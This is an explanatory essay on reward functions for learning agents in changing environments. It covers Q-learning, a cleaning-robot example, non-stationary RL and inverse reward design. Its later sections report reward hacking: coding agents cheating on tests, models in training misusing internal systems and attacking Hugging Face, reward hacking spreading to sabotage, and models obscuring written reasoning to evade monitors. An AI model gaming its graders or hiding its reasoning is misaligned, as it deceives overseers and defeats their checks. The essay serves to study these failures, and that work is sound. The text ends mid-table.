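# Specifying reward functions for learning agents in changing environments

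## Rewards, values and the ways an environment can change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the program receives after each action, and a rule called the reward function determines it. The designer supplies this rule but does not have to list the correct actions in advance, which is much of the method's appeal. Engineers have used it to play board games, control robots and traffic signals, recommend videos and train chatbots.

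A designer writes a reward function for certain conditions, but conditions change. Furniture moves, customers want different things, or a software update gives the agent new abilities. The agent may then keep doing what no longer earns reward, even though the reward function is still sound. Or the reward function may begin to reward behavior the designer never wanted. These failures can look similar from the outside, since in both the agent is busy with something useless. Faster learning will help the agent drop outdated habits sooner, but will also lead it to exploit a flawed reward function sooner.

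### The parts of a learning agent

Suppose a cleaning robot in a small flat has a scale under its dust bin, and its reward function gives one point for every gram of dirt that enters the bin. The agent is the learning program, and its environment is everything the program deals with, including the rooms, the dirt, and the robot's own wheels and scale. Singh, Lewis and colleagues argue for a division of this kind in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. They split the environment into an external and an internal part and locate the source of reward in the internal part, because an animal's reward signals arise inside the animal. The robot's points likewise come from its scale, so the program gets no points for dust the scale misses and one point for each gram of anything else that lands on it.

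A *state* is the agent's description of its situation at one moment: which room it is in, how much charge remains, what the floor sensor detects. An *action* is something it can do there, such as driving to the kitchen or switching on the suction. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. After the action the environment returns a new state and a reward, and the cycle repeats. Researchers write this arrangement as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the agent can ignore how it got there.)

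The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, with later rewards counting for less. The discounted return from a given moment is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, ten points on the next step count as 10, ten points one step later as 9, and ten points a step after that as 8.1. Ten points at every step forever add up to 100.

A *value function* is the agent's learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a state, or from an action in that state. The hallway has little dirt, so the robot earns almost no reward for driving through it, but it has high value because it leads to a filthy kitchen. An agent that considered only the next reward would have little reason to cross the hallway.

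### One step of Q-learning

Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning values, keeps a number Q(s,a) for every action a in every state s. After each action it adjusts that number:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,·) − Q(s,a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′,·) is the highest value the agent currently assigns to any action available in that state. The term in brackets is the error, the difference between the old estimate and the estimate implied by the latest step. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the agent corrects in each update.

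Suppose the robot is in the hallway and its estimate for "drive to the kitchen" is 20. It drives, picks up 2 grams of crumbs on the way, and arrives in the kitchen, where its best action has an estimated value of 40. With γ = 0.9, this step implies a value of 2 + 0.9 × 40 = 38. The error is 38 − 20 = 18, so with α = 0.1 the estimate rises by 0.1 × 18 = 1.8, to 21.8. If the same thing keeps happening, the estimate moves towards 38.

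Only 2 points of that 38 came from actual dirt, and the rest came from another estimate, the kitchen's 40. Q-learning calculates values partly from other estimates, so an error in the kitchen's value also makes the hallway's value wrong, and a correction has to pass back from one state to the previous one, a step at a time.

Q-learning provably finds the best policy for any finite Markov decision process, given endless exploration and suitable step sizes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (Padakandla, 2020) lists the usual assumptions behind such guarantees: rewards are bounded, and neither the transition function nor the reward function changes over time. The guarantee does not hold in a *non-stationary* environment, where the rules, contents or rewards change during the agent's life.

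### What the owner wants, what the scale measures, what the robot has learned

The robot's owner, who is also its designer, wants a clean floor, which is the *designer's objective*. The reward function gives one point per gram. It is a *proxy reward*, meaning that it stands in for the clean floor and matches it only under some conditions. The owner chose it because a robot can weigh its bin far more easily than it can judge a floor. The values in the Q-table are predictions of grams and have no direct connection to the designer's objective.

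Psychologists drew a related distinction long before such robots existed. A *primary reward* is rewarding from birth, without learning. In Clark Hull's drive theory, which Singh and colleagues review, food rewards a hungry animal because it reduces a bodily deficit. A neutral stimulus that regularly accompanies food, such as a sound, then becomes a *secondary* or learned reward. It fades unless it is paired with the primary reward often enough, which is called extinction. Singh and colleagues apply this distinction to machines, where the reward function corresponds to primary reward and the value function is the basis of secondary reward. For the robot, grams are the primary reward, while the kitchen doorway has only a learned value because of what usually lies behind it.

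It would be a mistake to equate primary reward with bodily needs. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space when they could eat, and the chance to explore goes on motivating animals without any renewed pairing with food, whereas a merely learned reward would have faded. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution made curiosity a primary reward too. A designer could do the same and give the robot a point for every corner it has not yet visited. What makes a reward primary is that it was there before learning began. (Whether it was a good choice is a further question, and to answer it Singh and colleagues use a fitness function, an outer measure by which they judge the agent's whole lifetime.)

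### The dirt moves to another room

For months the household has eaten in the kitchen. In an hour's outing, the robot collects 10 grams from the kitchen or 1 gram from the bedroom, so its estimates are 10 and 1. Then someone buys a television for the bedroom and everyone eats there. Now the kitchen yields nothing and the bedroom yields 10 grams.

The reward function is as good as before, because the owner still wants a robot that collects the most grams. But the robot drives to the kitchen because it has *outdated values*, which were right before the change and have not yet been corrected by experience.

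How long it goes on doing so depends on how it learns. If each trip is a complete episode, no later reward enters the sum and the update reduces to Q ← Q + α(r − Q). With α = 0.1, each fruitless trip cuts the kitchen's estimate by a tenth. If the robot always picks the room with the higher estimate, it needs 22 such trips before the kitchen drops below the bedroom's 1. With α = 0.5 it needs 4. A robot that instead averages all its past trips with equal weight, and has already made a thousand good trips to the kitchen, needs more than 9,000. Equal weighting works very well in a world that never changes, because it makes the most of every observation.

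But a large step size also makes the robot overreact to one unusually tidy afternoon and forget what it learned about the kitchen, which would be useful again if the television broke. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the core of its field as a balance among plasticity, stability and scalability. Plasticity is roughly the ability to learn new things, stability the ability to retain old ones, and scalability the ability to do both as tasks accumulate.

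No step size will help if the robot never revisits the room that changed. Suppose the kitchen stays at 10 grams while the bedroom rises to 30. If the robot only visits the kitchen, it gets exactly what it predicted, so the error is zero and its estimate for the bedroom is never corrected. To detect the change, it has to explore, which in practice often means taking a random action now and then.

All of these fix how the robot learns. Changing the reward instead would be a mistake. If the owner added a bonus for entering the bedroom, the robot would go where the dirt is today, but the bonus would send it to the wrong room as soon as the dirt moved again.

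Some agents stop learning before deployment, so they cannot correct a wrong value afterwards. If such an agent learned to "go to the kitchen" because doing so always coincided with collecting dirt in training, it may keep driving there when conditions change. This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent trained on a correct reward competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions.

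### A potted plant arrives

Suppose the dirt is in the kitchen again, and a visitor leaves a large potted plant on the floor. The robot can tip out the soil and vacuum it up, which puts 60 grams in the bin in an hour. An hour of ordinary cleaning still collects only 10 grams.

Before the plant came, dirt could reach the bin only from a dirty floor, so the policy that earned the most reward was also the one the owner liked best. The reward function hasn't changed, but with the plant in the room, digging earns six times as much reward as cleaning. The owner would rather leave the robot switched off than have it dig.

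This robot has no trouble learning. If its estimate for digging starts at 0 and α is 0.1, one exploratory hour of digging raises the estimate to 6 and a second raises it to 11.4, which is more than the 10 for cleaning. The learner that needed 22 trips to give up on an empty kitchen therefore needs two hours to prefer digging to cleaning. A larger step size or more exploration would only make it switch sooner.

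A robot with perfect values, one that knows exactly how much reward every action will bring, would behave well in only one of the two situations. When the dirt has moved, it would drive straight to the bedroom and the owner would be content. In the flat with the plant, it would still tip out the pot. Better learning brings an agent's values closer to the correct ones for its reward function, but it doesn't help when those correct values lead to bad behaviour.

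The owner might instead reward the fall in the amount of dirt on the floor over the hour, as measured by a camera. Tipping out 60 grams and collecting them again would then score 0, and cleaning would score 10. But dirt pushed under the sofa, out of the camera's view, would presumably also count as gone. Alternatively, the owner could keep the original reward and put the plant on a high shelf, which would restore the conditions under which grams were a good proxy.

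The reward function was wrong all along in the sense that it didn't pick out the right policy for every flat the robot could conceivably enter, and the plant exposed this. But in the flat the robot was in, it had picked out the right policy every day for months. Most usable reward functions are probably adequate only over some range of situations, so the practical question is whether a given change takes the agent outside that range.

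### The owner's wishes change

Now suppose the flat stays the same, but its owner takes a night job and sleeps during the day. The owner would gladly accept a dustier floor in exchange for silence until four in the afternoon, but the robot starts vacuuming at noon and collects its 10 grams an hour.

The robot's values are accurate, and its reward function measures what it always has, so the imaginary robot with perfect values also vacuums at noon. The only problem is that the reward function no longer matches what a person wants, and the robot's present sensors can't detect this.

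The owner can write a new rule, such as one that subtracts 20 points for every hour of noise before four. A designer who expects wishes to vary can instead put a "quiet" button on the robot and write a reward function that applies that penalty whenever someone has pressed it. The reward function then stays fixed when the wish changes, and the button's position becomes part of the state. This works only for wishes the designer provided buttons for. It also makes the robot's reward depend on what a person does with the button, which the robot's own behaviour may affect.

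A reward model is a trained network that predicts how people would judge a behaviour. Replacing the written rule with a reward model does not help by itself either, because the network learned from judgements people made before their wishes changed.

### The robot itself changes

Finally, the flat and the owner could stay the same while the manufacturer fits the robot with an arm that lets it open cupboards. If one cupboard holds a kilogram of flour, vacuuming up that flour would earn the robot as much reward as a hundred hours of ordinary vacuuming.

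The flour was always in the cupboard, but the owner never asked whether "one point per gram" gave sensible results there because the robot couldn't get in. The robot's new ability to use an arm causes *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in its training and those it later encounters.

*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) explains that learning can also change what an agent observes, because the agent acts differently in similar situations as its assessment of its actions develops. A clumsy robot that bumps around the middle of the room may learn to get behind the bookcase. If its owner checked the reward function only against the clumsy behaviour, they haven't checked it for the places the robot can now reach.

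Changes to the robot don't always spoil the reward. If the arm only lets it reach crumbs behind the radiator, grams remain a good proxy there. If a wheel wears out and the trip to the bedroom takes twice as long, the reward is still right, but the robot has to relearn its values, as when the dirt moved. When a change makes new situations reachable, somebody has to check whether the reward ranks the possible behaviours there as the owner would.

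### How research on non-stationary reinforcement learning defines the problem

Researchers have studied changing environments for decades, mostly using a definition that covers the moved dirt very well but the other cases unevenly. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a decision process as stationary if the joint distribution of next state and reward, given the current state and action, stays the same over time, and as non-stationary otherwise.

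Padakandla models a changing environment as a family of decision processes that share the same states and actions but have their own transition and reward functions. The environment switches from one process to another at moments called changepoints. If there are no changepoints, the problem is an ordinary stationary one; at the other extreme, the environment changes at every step. Change can also be gradual. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), the reward function stays fixed while a hidden quantity, which may follow something like a noisy sine wave, slowly alters how the environment responds to actions.

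The field's vocabulary can mislead here. *Demonstration-Guided Continual Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2025) uses a navigation task in which the reward is the negative squared distance to a goal, minus a small penalty for movement. The paper classifies moving the goal as a change in the reward function, and moving a puddle that lies in the agent's way as a change in dynamics. By the same classification, the reward function changes when dirt moves from the kitchen to the bedroom, because "vacuum in the kitchen" used to give 10 points and now gives 0.

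Both ways of speaking are consistent, but they differ in what the state contains. The navigating agent's state contains only its own position, so the reward for standing at a given spot changes when the goal moves. If the state also includes the goal's location, a single rule covers both arrangements. In this terminology, the reward function is the designer's rule, one point per gram, and it stays the same after the move.

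The standard measures of success are all based on reward. In *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025), for example, the agent has to maximise expected discounted return while dynamics and rewards switch from one period to the next. Theorists often prefer *regret*, the reward an agent missed by not acting optimally. In a changing environment the standard of comparison has to change too, so *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) uses dynamic regret, which is the difference between the value of the best policy for each episode and the value of the policy the agent followed, summed over all episodes. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how much the environment changes with a variation budget, which sums the largest changes in rewards and in transition probabilities from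 each episode to the next. The budget is larger for a flat where the dirt moves every week than for one where it moves once a year.

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) considers a wider range of changes. It studies agents whose trained parameters stay frozen and which adapt only through the record of past interaction in their input. Its list of what may change includes the reward specification, the dynamics, the observations, the actions available to the agent, and the model of people's preferences. That list would include the robot's new arm, which Padakandla's family of processes excludes because all its members share the same actions. For each kind of change, Run and Ding ask which parts of the record still describe the world the agent is acting in. If the reward specification changes, for example, the agent must reinterpret its feedback. They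 do not address whether anybody should want the new specification.

Most of this research takes the reward signal as given and studies how quickly an agent can adapt when it changes. That problem is hard and reasonable to isolate, but it excludes the case of the sleeping owner. If the owner's wishes change and nobody updates the reward function, the transitions and rewards stay the same, so the process still counts as stationary. The approach also gives an awkward result for the flat with the potted plant. With the plant there, the best available policy earns 60 points an hour, so a robot that keeps cleaning has a regret of 50 points an hour, or 400 over an eight-hour day, while a robot that spends the day digging up the plant has a regret of zero.

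## Hand-written rewards when agents find new options

The cleaning robot went wrong when a new arm gave it more options. Agents usually gain options in less visible ways. A larger neural network can represent policies that a smaller one can't, and an agent that trains for longer finds actions it would otherwise miss.

An agent is *reward hacking* when it gets a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward function, or in how the reward is measured, without doing what the designer wanted.

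### Nine proxy rewards in four simulators

By 2022 there were many anecdotes about reward hacking but little systematic study. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) set up experiments in which they could vary the agent's ability while keeping everything else fixed.

The experiments used four simulated tasks. In the first, the agent drives a few of the cars on a highway among simulated human drivers. In the second, it tightens or loosens social distancing rules across five stages for a population modelled on Austin, Texas, during the COVID epidemic. In the third, it gives insulin to a simulated diabetic every five minutes. In the fourth, it plays Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies along a river shooting at enemies.

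Each task had a true reward, which stood for the designer's objective, and one or more proxies. Each agent was trained on a proxy alone and then scored with the true reward. Some proxies contained the right quantities with the wrong weights. Others replaced the intended quantity with a different one, such as average speed instead of commuting time. Others measured traffic in only part of the road network.

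| Task | What the proxy did | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalised acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalised lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Replaced commuting time with average speed | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measured speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalised harm to health too little | No | No |
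| COVID | Left out political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gave smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Added a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Counted health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues kept the simulators and rewards fixed while enlarging the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. They call the sudden drops in true reward *phase transitions*, and these worried them most because a designer who extrapolates from smaller networks gets little warning.

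They also tried other ways of making an agent more capable. In traffic, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed roughly level. Giving the COVID agent better information through more virus testing had a similar but slight effect. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that undervalued smooth movement helped at first and then did harm, although larger networks had done no harm.

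### The car that never merges

The traffic agent controls a car that has to join a busy main road from a ramp. The designer wants short commutes but rewards high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slows the other cars a little, while larger ones learned to stop on the ramp and stay there.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty cars are on the main road. If the agent's car merges, all 21 travel at 27 metres per second. If it stops on the ramp, the other twenty travel at 30, so the average is 20 × 30 / 21 = 28.6 and stopping scores higher on the proxy. But over a 3-kilometre trip, merging gives everyone a commute of 111 seconds. If the car stays on the ramp, twenty people arrive after 100 seconds and one is still waiting when the simulation ends after an hour, so the average commute is at least 267 seconds.

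With fewer than nine cars on the main road, the same sum favours merging. A designer who tried out this proxy on a quiet road would have found nothing wrong with it, so busier traffic could expose the flaw as well as a larger network could. (It isn't obvious why stopping should take a larger network than merging.)

In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. At those prices, preventing a visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units, and the larger network's treatment was more expensive overall. Whether that is a failure depends on the patient, since someone with good insurance would probably choose the lower risk. The COVID result is open to a similar doubt, and both results are easier to defend than the stopped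 car. In the COVID task, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It did badly only because the true reward included the political damage from acting before people could see a crisis.

More ability didn't always hurt. Agents rewarded for surviving in Riverraid while shooting as little as possible flew better as their networks grew, and so passed more checkpoints and scored more points by the true reward. (A few instead exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.)

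In most of these tasks, the proxy reward correlated with the true reward even for agents that were hacking the proxy, so a designer can't rely on correlation to screen out bad proxies. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted network. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

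### Paying for a step along the way

A much smaller flaw in the reward function can also cause problems. Suppose the robot's owner gives it a few points for entering the hallway because the hallway leads to the kitchen. The value function already accounts for this, so the owner is treating the hallway's value as reward. *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Van Roy (2025), shows how severe the consequences can be.

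His example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state that gives no reward, because it rarely manages to leave. When it does leave, it loses 1 point in an intermediate state, gains a large number of points at a goal, and returns to the common state. Suppose the goal gives 100 points and the agent spends an average of 1,000 steps in the common state before leaving. Each round then takes about 1,002 steps and earns 99 points, or roughly 0.1 points per step.

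Suppose the designer gives the intermediate state 5 points instead of −1. A full round still earns only about 0.1 points per step, but an agent that stays in the intermediate state collects 5 points every step. Under the true reward, the agent loses a point every step, which is the worst any policy can do.

### A theorem about rewards fixed in advance

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that such failures tend to become catastrophic once an agent is capable enough. In their model, an *outcome* is a complete record of what happens, and an environment gives the probability of each outcome under each policy. The designer's true reward r\* scores every outcome between −1 and 1. Since r\* is too complicated to write down, the designer supplies a proxy r̂. The agent then learns about its environment and follows the policy with the highest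 expected proxy reward. Both rewards are *consequentialist*, meaning they score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about.

They define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorant agent. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward function would rearrange the world into whatever scores highest, and little that people care about would probably survive. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold v, set between the two robots' performance levels.

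Their main theorem gives the least information about r\* that the proxy must contain for expected performance to reach v:

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(v‖b)

Here b is the expected true reward from maximising an arbitrary reward function, plus half a standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b)), measured in bits, which grows as b approaches zero. p is the highest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome if it tries.

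The factor 1/p appears because the agent may be unable to reach any particular safe outcome, so a proxy that picks out only one isn't enough. If one outcome in a thousand is reachable, the designer needs a proxy that picks out about a thousand safe outcomes for the agent to expect to reach one.

Suppose v is 0.5, b is 0.001 and p is one in a billion. D is then about 4 bits, so the proxy must contain 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot of human judgement, but hardly an impossible amount. Marklund and colleagues get far larger figures for a coding agent because they assume that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the agent might need millions or billions of outcomes specified. For D alone to reach a terabyte with v at 0.5, b would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. The inequality holds in both cases, but how alarming it is depends almost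 entirely on the values assumed.

The most obvious objection is probably to the assumption that the scores of different outcomes are independent. It implies that an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next blackout, and people's preferences clearly aren't like that. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version of the result, in which outcomes fall into clusters that share a score. They argue that 1/p stays large in this version too, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together.

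This seems doubtful for large clusters. "The power grid runs much as it did last year" covers an enormous number of possible records, and a competent agent could nearly always bring about one of them. With p close to 1, the requirement in the example above falls to 4 bits. The theorem would then no longer prove that safety is unachievable. The agent could still be unsafe, because the theorem gives only a minimum, and a proxy can contain far more information than that and still rank a disaster first.

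The theorem also requires an agent that optimises without limit. Marklund and colleagues show that with a mild condition, and however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy beats doing nothing useful if the agent optimises it gently enough. Pan's smaller networks, which merged, fit this picture. Finally, the proxy stays fixed from the start, which developers needn't accept. Marklund and colleagues say themselves that updating it continually should work better, and leave open whether that would avert catastrophe. (Inverse reward design, in which the agent treats the written reward as evidence of what its designer meant, drops a different assumption, that the agent takes the proxy literally.)

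### Coding agents and their tests

Developers now train language models to write software partly by running automatic tests on the code and rewarding the model when the code passes. Passing a test is a proxy for working code. An agent that can run commands on a computer has options the test's author may not have considered, including interfering with the test.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, encountered this in June while trying to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR defines cheating as trying to score better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies, and it detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

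METR normally marks cheating attempts as failures, which put Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40. Counting the attempts as successes put it beyond 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400, but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of these figures robust. Other evidence suggested that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models at software work, so the 270-hour figure probably reflects loopholes in the tests more than programming ability.

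Sol wasn't learning during these tests, so its cheating doesn't show what went wrong in training. The reward function may have rewarded cheating, in which case the model learned the behaviour it was rewarded for. Or the reward function may have been sound, and the model learned to aim for a passing grade because in training that always coincided with doing the task. That would be goal misgeneralisation, which repairing the reward function wouldn't fix.

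Developers' own reports show that training sometimes rewards cheating. Rogero (2026) collects several in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI. When the Qwen team blocked some actions that its coding agents were misusing, the agents tried to get the same result by other means. At OpenAI, models in training exploited an internal software system for more than two months, until it crashed in early July 2026. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and continued training, but within days the models found another way to misuse the system. Shortly afterwards, they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks.

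Rogero also describes a study in which OpenAI and the research group Apollo gave OpenAI's o3 model conflicting beliefs about what people wanted and what the grader would reward. As training progressed, the model increasingly did what it believed the grader would reward. If this result holds more widely, such training teaches models to aim for whatever graders reward, and removing one exploit doesn't remove that tendency.

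A flawed reward can also damage goals unrelated to the original task. A team from Anthropic and Redwood Research, including Hubinger (2025), gave a model information about reward hacking and then trained it in Anthropic's real coding environments. The model learned to hack them, as expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious actors and attempt sabotage in other settings, though the researchers had trained it only on coding.

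The evidence so far is mixed on whether more capable language models hack more often, as Pan's results might suggest. According to Rogero, the software company Cursor found that they generally do, except for GPT models, while more capable models hacked less on a benchmark called SpecBench. Training method seems to matter too. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on multi-step computing tasks that offered both an honest solution and shortcuts. DeepSeek-V3, which its developers trained mainly on examples after the initial training on text, took shortcuts in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which has the same architecture and initial training but then learned by reinforcement, took them in 13.9%. All of the later training differed between the two models, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap.

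### When patching keeps up

One reply is that developers can fix each exploit when they find it, and even Marklund and colleagues agree that this is typically possible. Some fixes are easy. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studies coding models that rewrite their own tests, and concedes that removing their permission to edit the tests is generally simpler than intervening inside the model.

Thaman tested such fixes by protecting the files used for grading, restricting what the agents could read, and adding stricter checks on their intermediate work. Shortcuts fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

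But these models weren't learning in the hardened environment, so they couldn't search for its remaining weaknesses by trial and error, as a model in training can. The OpenAI models did this within days. Better learning algorithms are unlikely to help either. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) put language models in small text-based worlds with flawed rewards and found that reinforcement learning did not correct their behaviour, much as more practice only strengthened the cleaning robot's preference for digging.

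Hacking also returns when tasks get harder. Thaman made the honest solutions more laborious without adding new shortcuts, so that a typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. R1-Zero's hacking rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had taken no shortcuts on the standard tasks, took them in 1.8% of the harder ones. An increase that small in one model could be chance, but none of the 13 models improved, and the overall pattern is very unlikely to be chance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) likewise found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that take people eight hours or more. Developers give more capable agents harder work, so a fix that is enough for this year's tasks may be inadequate next year. Thaman expects diminishing returns unless the tests improve along with the models.

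Patching is therefore most likely to keep up when the grader can check the result independently, using nothing the agent can alter, and when doing the task honestly still takes fairly little effort. A program that sorts a list is easy to check this way. A large piece of software that has to run for years is much harder to check, because any practical set of tests leaves most of its behaviour unexamined.

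Some patches target the signs of hacking but leave the agent able to hack. Rogero cites research in which developers trained a model against a monitor that read its written reasoning. Such training can lead a model to keep hacking while obscuring its reasoning. In the experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts produced good behaviour in chat-style tests, but Rogero notes that the misbehaviour persisted in more complex tasks. A developer who counted only the visible cases would have thought both fixes had worked.

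It can be hard to tell which kind of fix was made. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI had changed its training in several ways, including how it graded the model during reinforcement learning. But Astra is also better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there. OpenAI found this mostly in tests where it told the model to evade monitoring, and says that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

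Astra may have fewer flags because it misbehaves less, because it leaves fewer traces, or both. METR raised this possibility in June, when it said that Sol's open misbehavior was somewhat reassuring and that a successor showing much less misbehavior might worry it more. It argued that evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to tell the difference, and they don't usually get that access in evaluations before release.

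## Inferring what a written reward meant on new terrain

The agents in Pan's simulators optimized their reward functions exactly as written, as reinforcement learners normally do. People rarely follow instructions so literally. A gardener told to clear a flower bed who finds a sapling planted there yesterday will probably suspect that whoever gave the order didn't know about the sapling. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) tried to formalize this kind of inference for robots.

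In their example, an engineer, Alice, wants her robot, Rob, to drive to a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She expects only lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function for those and checks that Rob behaves well on them. Rob then goes to work somewhere that also has lava. Alice's objective hasn't changed, since she never wanted Rob to be destroyed, and neither has the reward function. But she never chose a value for lava, so the reward function gives it an arbitrary one, and Rob may drive through it if that route is shorter.

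Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that Rob treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants, and interpret it in light of the environment she wrote it for. In a place without lava, a reward function that forbids lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour. Alice had no reason to prefer one to the other, so Rob can't conclude from her choice that she doesn't mind lava. They compare this to how people understand "some of the apples are red". Listeners usually take it to mean that not all are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. That inference would fail if saying "all" would have made no difference to the speaker.

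### From one written reward to many possible ones

Suppose Rob describes any path by its *features*, which here are the numbers of squares of each terrain it crosses. A reward function is then a list of weights, one per terrain, and the reward for a path is the sum of each count times its weight. Let w\* be the weights that express Alice's objective, w̃ the weights she actually wrote, and M̃ the training environment she had in mind. A robot that pursues w̃ in M̃ will produce certain feature counts on average, written φ̃. The model assumes that Alice tends to choose proxies that lead to behaviour she likes:

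P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w\*·φ̃)

The product w\*·φ̃ is the true reward of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training. The formula does not depend on the behaviour it would produce elsewhere. The number β represents how good a reward designer Rob assumes Alice to be. At β = 0 Rob can infer nothing from her choice, and he can infer more as β increases.

Rob needs to reason in the other direction, from the proxy back to the objective, which is where the name *inverse reward design* comes from. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a candidate w after seeing the proxy (the *posterior*) is

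P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is how likely the candidate was before Alice wrote anything. The normalising constant Z(w) sums exp(β w·φ̃) over every proxy she could have written, using the feature counts each would have produced. Dividing by Z(w) gives the chance that she would write this proxy if she wanted w. Without Z(w), a candidate could look more likely just by assigning a high reward to every possible path.

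Z(w) also takes the most computation, because Rob has to solve a planning problem for each proxy Alice could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One uses a limited sample of proxies. The other sums over paths instead of proxies, as if Alice had demonstrated the training behaviour β times, which lets Rob use *inverse reinforcement learning*, an older family of methods that infer a reward function from demonstrations.

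### Grass, dirt and an unknown weight

A small example with invented numbers shows what Rob can and can't infer. The training map offers two ways to the target, one over 6 squares of dirt and one over 4 squares of grass. Alice's proxy gives −1 for each square of dirt, −3 for each square of grass and 0 for lava. The dirt route scores −6 and the grass route −12, so Rob takes the dirt, and φ̃ is 6 dirt, 0 grass and 0 lava. (Both routes reach the target, so its reward cancels out.)

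Under one candidate for what Alice wants, grass really is worth −3. Under a second, it is worth −1, the same as dirt, so she would have preferred the shorter grass route at −4. This example assumes that the only other proxy she could have written would have sent Rob over the grass, and that β is 1. The chance that she writes the proxy she did is then e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻¹²), or 0.998, under the first candidate and e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴), or 0.12, under the second. If the two candidates started out equally likely, the first is now about eight times as likely as the second. With β at 0.1, which describes a much less reliable Alice, it is only 1.4 times as likely.

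The dirt route crosses no grass, so both candidates give it a reward of −6. Rob can tell them apart only through the normalising constant Z(w), because they differ in the reward they give the route Alice's proxy avoided.

Lava is different because neither route crosses any. Its weight is multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of Z(w), so a candidate in which lava is worth −20 fits Alice's choice exactly as well as one in which it is worth 0 or +20. The zero Alice wrote for lava is therefore not evidence of its value, and Rob's beliefs about lava stay as they were before she wrote anything, however large β is.

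### Planning for the worst case

Now Rob starts work on a map where one route has 3 squares of dirt and 1 of lava, and a detour has 8 squares of dirt. The proxy, taken literally, gives −3 for the lava route and −8 for the detour. Suppose Rob considers lava weights of −20, 0 and +20 equally likely.

| Route | Lava worth −20 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +20 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
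| Through the lava | −23 | −3 | 17 | −3 | −23 |
| Detour | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

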